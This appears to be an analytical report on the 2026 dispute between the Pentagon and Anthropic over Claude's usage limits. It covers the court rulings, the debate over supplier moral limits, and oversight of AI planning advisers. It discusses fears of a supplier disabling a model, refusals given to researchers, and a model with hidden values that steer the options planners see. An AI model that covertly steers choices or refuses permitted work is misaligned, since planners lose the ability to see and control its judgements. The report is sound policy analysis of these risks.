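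Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the concerns understandable, but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

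The Pentagon then used two laws against Anthropic, which challenged their use in two courts. Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under the first law was illegal. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, but she found that the evidence showed the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The Pentagon had first claimed that the company might disable Claude during an operation, but it had no evidence against Anthropic's account that the company cannot reach, alter or observe a model once the military has deployed it.

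The second law covers manipulation by "any person", and the Pentagon won the case under it. On 25 September, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the question "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He reasoned that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the military cannot use AI that stays "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deceptive subversion, not a supplier's open enforcement of terms the government dislikes.

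The two courts could reach opposite results because they applied different laws, and Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the law she applied. But the judges disagree about what happened, since Lin found that the government was retaliating for speech, whereas Katsas found that it excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

Several other facts are in dispute:

- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, declared that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.
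- An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president. Michael feared that the company might make its software stop working. Lin treats it as undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to that use.
- The government cited a health agency whose researchers got refusals from Claude. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists this among the evidence that made the Pentagon's fear reasonable. According to Lin, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

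Neither of Anthropic's two limits prohibited planning advice. But on 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the company's terms bar "battlefield management applications", which would include many AI systems that advise planners (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The restrictions in the court record are narrower, though the line between planning and autonomous warfare is uncertain. A system that plans a battle and sends its orders directly to armed drones might count as both.

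On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), writing in Lawfare two days later, thought a rehearing was likely because the same court had overturned several earlier rulings in the executive's favour. Meanwhile, defence contractors may not use Claude in their Pentagon work but may use it elsewhere, according to MeriTalk.

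### May a supplier set moral limits?

The case for state control starts with accountability. Voters can remove a government that fights a war badly or cruelly, but they cannot remove a company's board. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may decline the government's business, but may not embed itself in military systems and then keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Such a veto could also endanger soldiers. If a brigade has planned its supply run with one adviser and the software refuses a request at 17:30, soldiers may die during the argument over terms of service. Allowing one company to build its morality into a state's adviser would also allow a company with much worse morality to do the same.

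Wei and Shu (2026) argue in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that a state can keep a human in the loop and still lose authority if a supplier's policies determine which options that person sees. A supplier can cause this loss without bad intentions by training a model to refuse, updating it, withdrawing it, or withholding the information needed to explain what it did. Wei and Shu would therefore treat every model as replaceable and have the state own the software that chooses between models, applies the rules, keeps the logs and requires human approval. Their test for a buyer is whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or left.

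The proposal is a design argument and includes no trial. It would protect a state well against withdrawal of the model, but much less well against values hidden in it. An outer layer of software can block a plan, but it cannot supply one that the model never generated or detect whether the model gives civilians too much or too little weight. Running two suppliers' models on the same problem would at least reveal some differences between them.

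The supplier's case rests partly on what it knows about its product. Anthropic says that its models are not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and a manufacturer that believes its product will fail in some use has good reason not to sell it for that use. Anthropic had put its limits in writing, and the Pentagon had worked with them for months. "All lawful uses" is not a firm limit, because law often lags behind technology and the government that wants the freedom to act also interprets the law in secret. The people who build a system are also moral agents, so having an elected customer does not excuse a company that helps to cause deaths.

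The designation may also discourage suppliers from being candid. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement will have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Armies need suppliers to tell them what an AI adviser cannot do. A supplier that has seen a competitor lose its contracts over such a warning may soften its own or leave it out.

The two positions are more compatible than the parties make them sound. A state can make the final decisions about its plans while a supplier decides what it is willing to sell, and Lin accepts that the Pentagon is free to choose its vendor. The conflict becomes serious when the state has no good alternative, when it punishes the supplier for refusing as well as buying elsewhere, or when it cannot see the supplier's limits. The Pentagon knew about the two red lines because they were in the contract. A model trained to rank bloodier plans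 lower would have been harder to detect. Testing each new version would catch a large change of this kind, and Lin noted that the government had not explained why its tests were inadequate. But tests cover only a sample of cases, and in the CSIS study, changing only the country's name changed the advice.

A planner's autonomy depends less on whether the supplier or the government sets her AI adviser's limits than on how much judgement the adviser leaves to her. If the supplier trains it to refuse any plan that cuts power to a hospital, the patients are probably safer, but she has not weighed the decision herself, and if the refusal comes without a reason she may not learn about the hospital. If the government has the refusal removed and she just approves the six-hour cut that the software recommends, she has not weighed the decision either. An adviser that drafts the plan and reports that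 the hospital's generators last four hours leaves more of the judgement to her than one with the supplier's or the government's answer built in. Some limits should still be firm, since no army should want help planning a massacre.

### Tests, records and review

Testing before fielding is the best-established institutional measure. Lin's order describes how it worked for Claude. Before each new model went into operational use, cloud providers and the Pentagon tested its security and gave it prompts that imitated real tasks. They compared its answers with those of a baseline model and of humans. Anthropic did not run or supervise the tests. Testers could easily extend this procedure by giving the model sets of plans with different civilian tolls and comparing its rankings with those of experienced officers. No published result shows that anyone has done so.

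Independent testing is hard to secure. The Pentagon's operational testing office reports to the secretary of defense, not to the programs it examines. In May 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half. Software developers and commands can still test their own systems, but they want those systems to pass.

Outside auditors can find faults without getting them corrected. The Government Accountability Office pointed to deficiencies in the target database years before the Minab strike. An independent reviewer of AI systems that advise planners would need the power to delay their deployment, or at least the right to a public response to its findings.

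The records that exist are often not the useful ones. The government version of Claude scores the risk of each prompt and stores the scores where Anthropic cannot see them. Such a log might show that somebody asked about nerve gas, but not which plans a staff rejected or why a commander accepted twelve expected deaths. Those facts would have to come from the staff's own papers, and none of the policies in the table clearly requires a planner to record what the adviser proposed and why she agreed.

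Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of any new weapon, "means or method of warfare". Whether an AI adviser counts is unsettled. A program that plans routes to suit fuel supplies probably does not, but one that repeatedly determines which neighbourhoods an army attacks looks more like a method of warfare. States could review AI advisers voluntarily without settling the question. They would have to repeat the review when the model changes, which for commercial models can be several times a year.

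### Education, lawyers and legislators

Officer education is the only measure that has come close to being evaluated. The West Point comparison of cadets with civilians is suggestive, but the cadets had not been randomly assigned to a course on AI. An army could run a proper trial cheaply by teaching half of a staff college class with planted errors and the other half with lectures, then giving both halves the same flawed plan six months later.

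The Protocol also requires states to have legal advisers available to commanders. Most large armies do, and this is probably the oldest institutional check on a plan. Lawyers can be useful only if they are consulted before the options are narrowed. A lawyer who is shown three routes through a town can say which are lawful, but she may never learn that there is a route around it. She also needs to be free to give unwelcome advice, and Hegseth's dismissal of the Army's and Air Force's top lawyers in February 2025 gave their successors a reason to be cautious about giving it.

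AI could improve or worsen access to legal advice. Some agents on the Pentagon's platform already answer questions about the law of armed conflict. A lieutenant with no lawyer nearby may be better off using such an agent than relying on memory. But a staff with a lawyer nearby may stop consulting him, even though he, unlike the agent, can refuse to endorse a plan and report it to his own superiors. It would be simple to count how often staffs consult their lawyers before and after they start using an agent, but no army appears to have published such a count.

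Congress has focused on weapons. It requires periodic reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons and notice of any change to Directive 3000.09, but neither requirement covers AI systems that advise planners. When Hegseth designated Anthropic, he informed congressional committees, as the law required, but his letters did not describe any less drastic measures he had considered. The committees therefore could not tell from the letters whether removing a widely used model from military networks was necessary.

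Courts have examined that removal in detail, but only because a company with money and lawyers sued. They reviewed the choice of supplier, and even on that question the D.C. Circuit was reluctant to intervene. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the court declined to suspend the exclusion, citing the danger of judges managing how the department secures AI "during an active military conflict". A family whose town lay on a route recommended by an AI adviser would have far more trouble getting a hearing, and would first have to find out that planners had used one. Legislators can ask for information without suing, and a committee could demand the same periodic report for planning advisers as for autonomous weapons, including which models staffs use, who set the value weights, and how often officers caught the errors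 that testers had planted.
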